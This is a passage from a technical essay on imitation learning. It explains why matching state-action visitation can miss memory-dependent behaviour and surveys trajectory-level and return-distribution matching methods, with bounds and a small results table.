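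The policies in *RAIL* act on the current state alone, so matching the state-action visits exactly would also have matched the worst trajectories. If the heavier tail is real, it comes from a difference in visits that remained after training.

### One coin toss or a hundred

Two policies can have identical visitation distributions and still behave differently. Suppose a task has one state, two actions and 100 steps. The "repeater" tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to choose an action, and takes that action at all 100 steps. The "tosser" tosses a new coin at every step. Both take action 1 with probability ½ at each step, so they have the same visitation distribution and the same expected reward, even if the reward function changes from step to step.

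The number of times the repeater takes action 1 is either 0 or 100, with a standard deviation of 50. For the tosser, the standard deviation is √(100 × ¼) = 5. Suppose each action sends a patient to one of two clinics, and each clinic can treat 60 people a day. The repeater overloads one of them every day, while the tosser does so on about 3.5% of days. No reward on state-action pairs can penalise an overload, because an overload depends on the day's total and the state contains no count.

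The repeater in this example has to remember its toss or, equivalently, pick one of two fixed policies at random before the first step. Two policies that depend only on the current state would not work, because the visitation distribution of such a policy determines its action probabilities in every state it visits, and therefore the distribution of its trajectories. Some algorithms produce policies that make a random choice at the start. The convergence theorem of Zhang, Cai and colleagues, for instance, is about such a policy, and it covers the average over the initial choice, not what happens in a single run.

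Laroche and colleagues prove that any finite history possible under a policy with memory is also possible under its memoryless replacement, but the history's probability can be very different under the two policies. A run of 100 steps with action 1 has probability ½ under the repeater and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ under the tosser.

Adding the first action to the state would reveal the difference, but the designer would need to know that the first action is what matters. From the second step on, the repeater always matches its first action and the tosser matches its own half the time, which raises the total variation distance from 0 to 0.495.

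### Comparing whole trajectories

A more general remedy is to let rewards depend on the whole trajectory. If R contains every such reward with values between 0 and 1, the R-distance is the total variation distance between the two policies' distributions over trajectories. For the repeater and the tosser, this distance is 1 − 2⁻⁹⁹.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that a common form of behavioural cloning already estimates this distribution. It picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, so this is also the policy under which the recorded trajectories are most likely. If the expert belongs to a finite class Π, then with probability at least 1−δ

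Σ_τ (√P_L(τ) − √P_E(τ))² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

where P_L(τ) and P_E(τ) are the probabilities of trajectory τ under the learner and the expert, and n is the number of demonstrations. The left-hand side is the squared Hellinger distance, and the TV is at most its square root. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 3,400 trajectories are enough for a TV of 0.1, however long each trajectory is.

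The same analysis also explains how cloning can avoid the extra horizon factor. Let ρ be the probability that, somewhere along a trajectory of one policy, the other would have chosen a different action. The loss is at most ρ times the range of total reward. The probability of a trajectory without disagreement is the product of its transition probabilities and both policies' action probabilities, so it is the same whichever policy is acting. ρ therefore has the same value on the expert's trajectories as on the learner's. The bound works best for a deterministic expert, where the loss shrinks like 1/n. If the expert randomises, independent draws disagree even when the policies are identical, and the guaranteed rate is generally 1/√n.

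The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many kinds of memory the class allows. If the only candidates are the repeater and the tosser, one demonstration almost certainly identifies the expert. If an expert's last action can instead depend arbitrarily on every state before it, seeing that action after one sequence of states gives no information about the action after any other sequence. For such experts, Lazzati and Metelli prove an exponential lower bound in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*. With 11 states and 7 steps, a learner with 999,999 demonstrations can still have an expected TV of at least 0.18, even if it knows the transition rule.

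Leaving memory out of the class avoids this problem but introduces an error that more data can't remove. The best memoryless copy of the repeater is the tosser, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the repeater to the tosser is 99 log 2, or about 69. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rate applies to memoryless learners, so it can't reduce this figure.

### Comparing how each trajectory divides its time

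Total reward depends on how a trajectory divides its time among states, so one can compare trajectories by these divisions and ignore their other features. *A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother et al., 2024) computes the discounted share of time spent in each state separately for every trajectory. The usual visitation distribution is the average of these shares, but the paper keeps the full distribution of shares across trajectories.

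In their example, an agent walks to the fork of a T-shaped maze, then turns back with probability 1/6, goes right with probability 1/2 or goes left with probability 1/3. The average combines the three routes into one distribution, whereas their version keeps a separate distribution for each route, along with its probability. They prove that their version determines the distribution of returns (total discounted rewards) for every non-random reward on states. Treating each state-action pair as a state extends this result to the coin policies. Without discounting, the repeater's share of action 1 is 0 or 1, while the tosser's stays near 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

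Wiltzer and colleagues learn these distributions with a two-level MMD, in which one kernel compares states and another compares the resulting distributions. This requires more data because each observation is now a whole trajectory. Reaching an MMD error of 0.1 then takes 100 independent trajectories, or 10,000 steps in the coin task, instead of 100 independent state-action pairs.

### Matching the distribution of returns

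If the reward is known, each trajectory can be reduced to a single number, its return. Lazzati and Metelli train the learner to bring its distribution of returns close to the expert's in W1, with the difference in return as the ground distance. With a reward of 1 for action 1, the W1 distance between the repeater's returns and the tosser's is about 46 out of a possible 100.

A small W1 distance between return distributions bounds more than the difference in their means. In a task of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, if the W1 distance between a policy's returns and the expert's is ε, their mean returns differ by at most ε, their variances by at most 4Hε, and their average returns over the worst fraction α of trajectories by at most ε/α.

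The learner needs some memory to match the expert's distribution of total reward. In a three-step example, the second step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses a reward of 0 or 1 for the third. The expert always chooses so that the total is 1. A memoryless learner can't base its choice on the second step's reward, so its total is 1 only half of the time, and the W1 distance between its distribution of totals and the expert's is 0.5 whatever it does.

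Lazzati and Metelli prove that a learner can reproduce the expert's return distribution exactly by remembering only the step number and the reward collected so far. In each state, the learner copies how often the expert chose each action at that step and with that running total. In the coin task, this even recovers the repeater, because the running total after one step reveals the toss. To limit the number of possible totals, they round rewards to multiples of θ, which adds an error of at most Hθ.

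They turn this into two algorithms:

- RS-BC counts the expert's actions for each combination of state, step and running total. It needs no access to the environment, but its guarantee grows with the number of states and like H⁶/ε³.
- RS-KT estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations, then uses the known transition rule and a linear program to find the policy that comes closest. It needs at most (2H²/ε²) ln(2/δ) demonstrations, regardless of the number of states and actions.

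For 100 steps, ε = 5 and δ = 0.05, the RS-KT bound is about 3,000 demonstrations. It is this low because returns are single numbers, and W1 is easy to estimate in one dimension. Accounting for rare disasters takes far more demonstrations. To guarantee the average return over the worst thousandth of trajectories to within one unit, ε must be 0.001, which raises the bound to about 74 billion.

Lazzati and Metelli tested the algorithms on 50 randomly generated problems with two states, two actions and five steps, where the experts had memory. The table gives the average W1 between the learner's and the expert's returns, which range from 0 to 5. MIMIC-MD, an earlier method, uses the transition rule but, like ordinary cloning, learns a memoryless policy.

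| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The memoryless methods stopped improving at about 0.068, as the theory predicts. That is 1.4% of the range, so ignoring memory does little harm in these random problems, unlike in the coin task. When the expert was memoryless, ordinary cloning did best at every sample size. With 300 states and five actions, RS-BC stayed at about 0.17 even with 10,000 demonstrations. RS-KT's initial estimate of the expert's returns was within 0.043 after 300 demonstrations, but the linear program was too slow to run on a problem that large.

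A learner that does not know the reward must match the expert's returns under every reward at once. Lazzati and Metelli show that, up to logarithmic factors, SAH³/ε² demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's returns under all rewards between 0 and 1, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. They have no efficient algorithm for finding a policy that matches all of these returns. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead learns a reward that is itself random. Its objective uses first-order stochastic dominance, which requires the expert to be at least as likely as the learner to exceed any given return.
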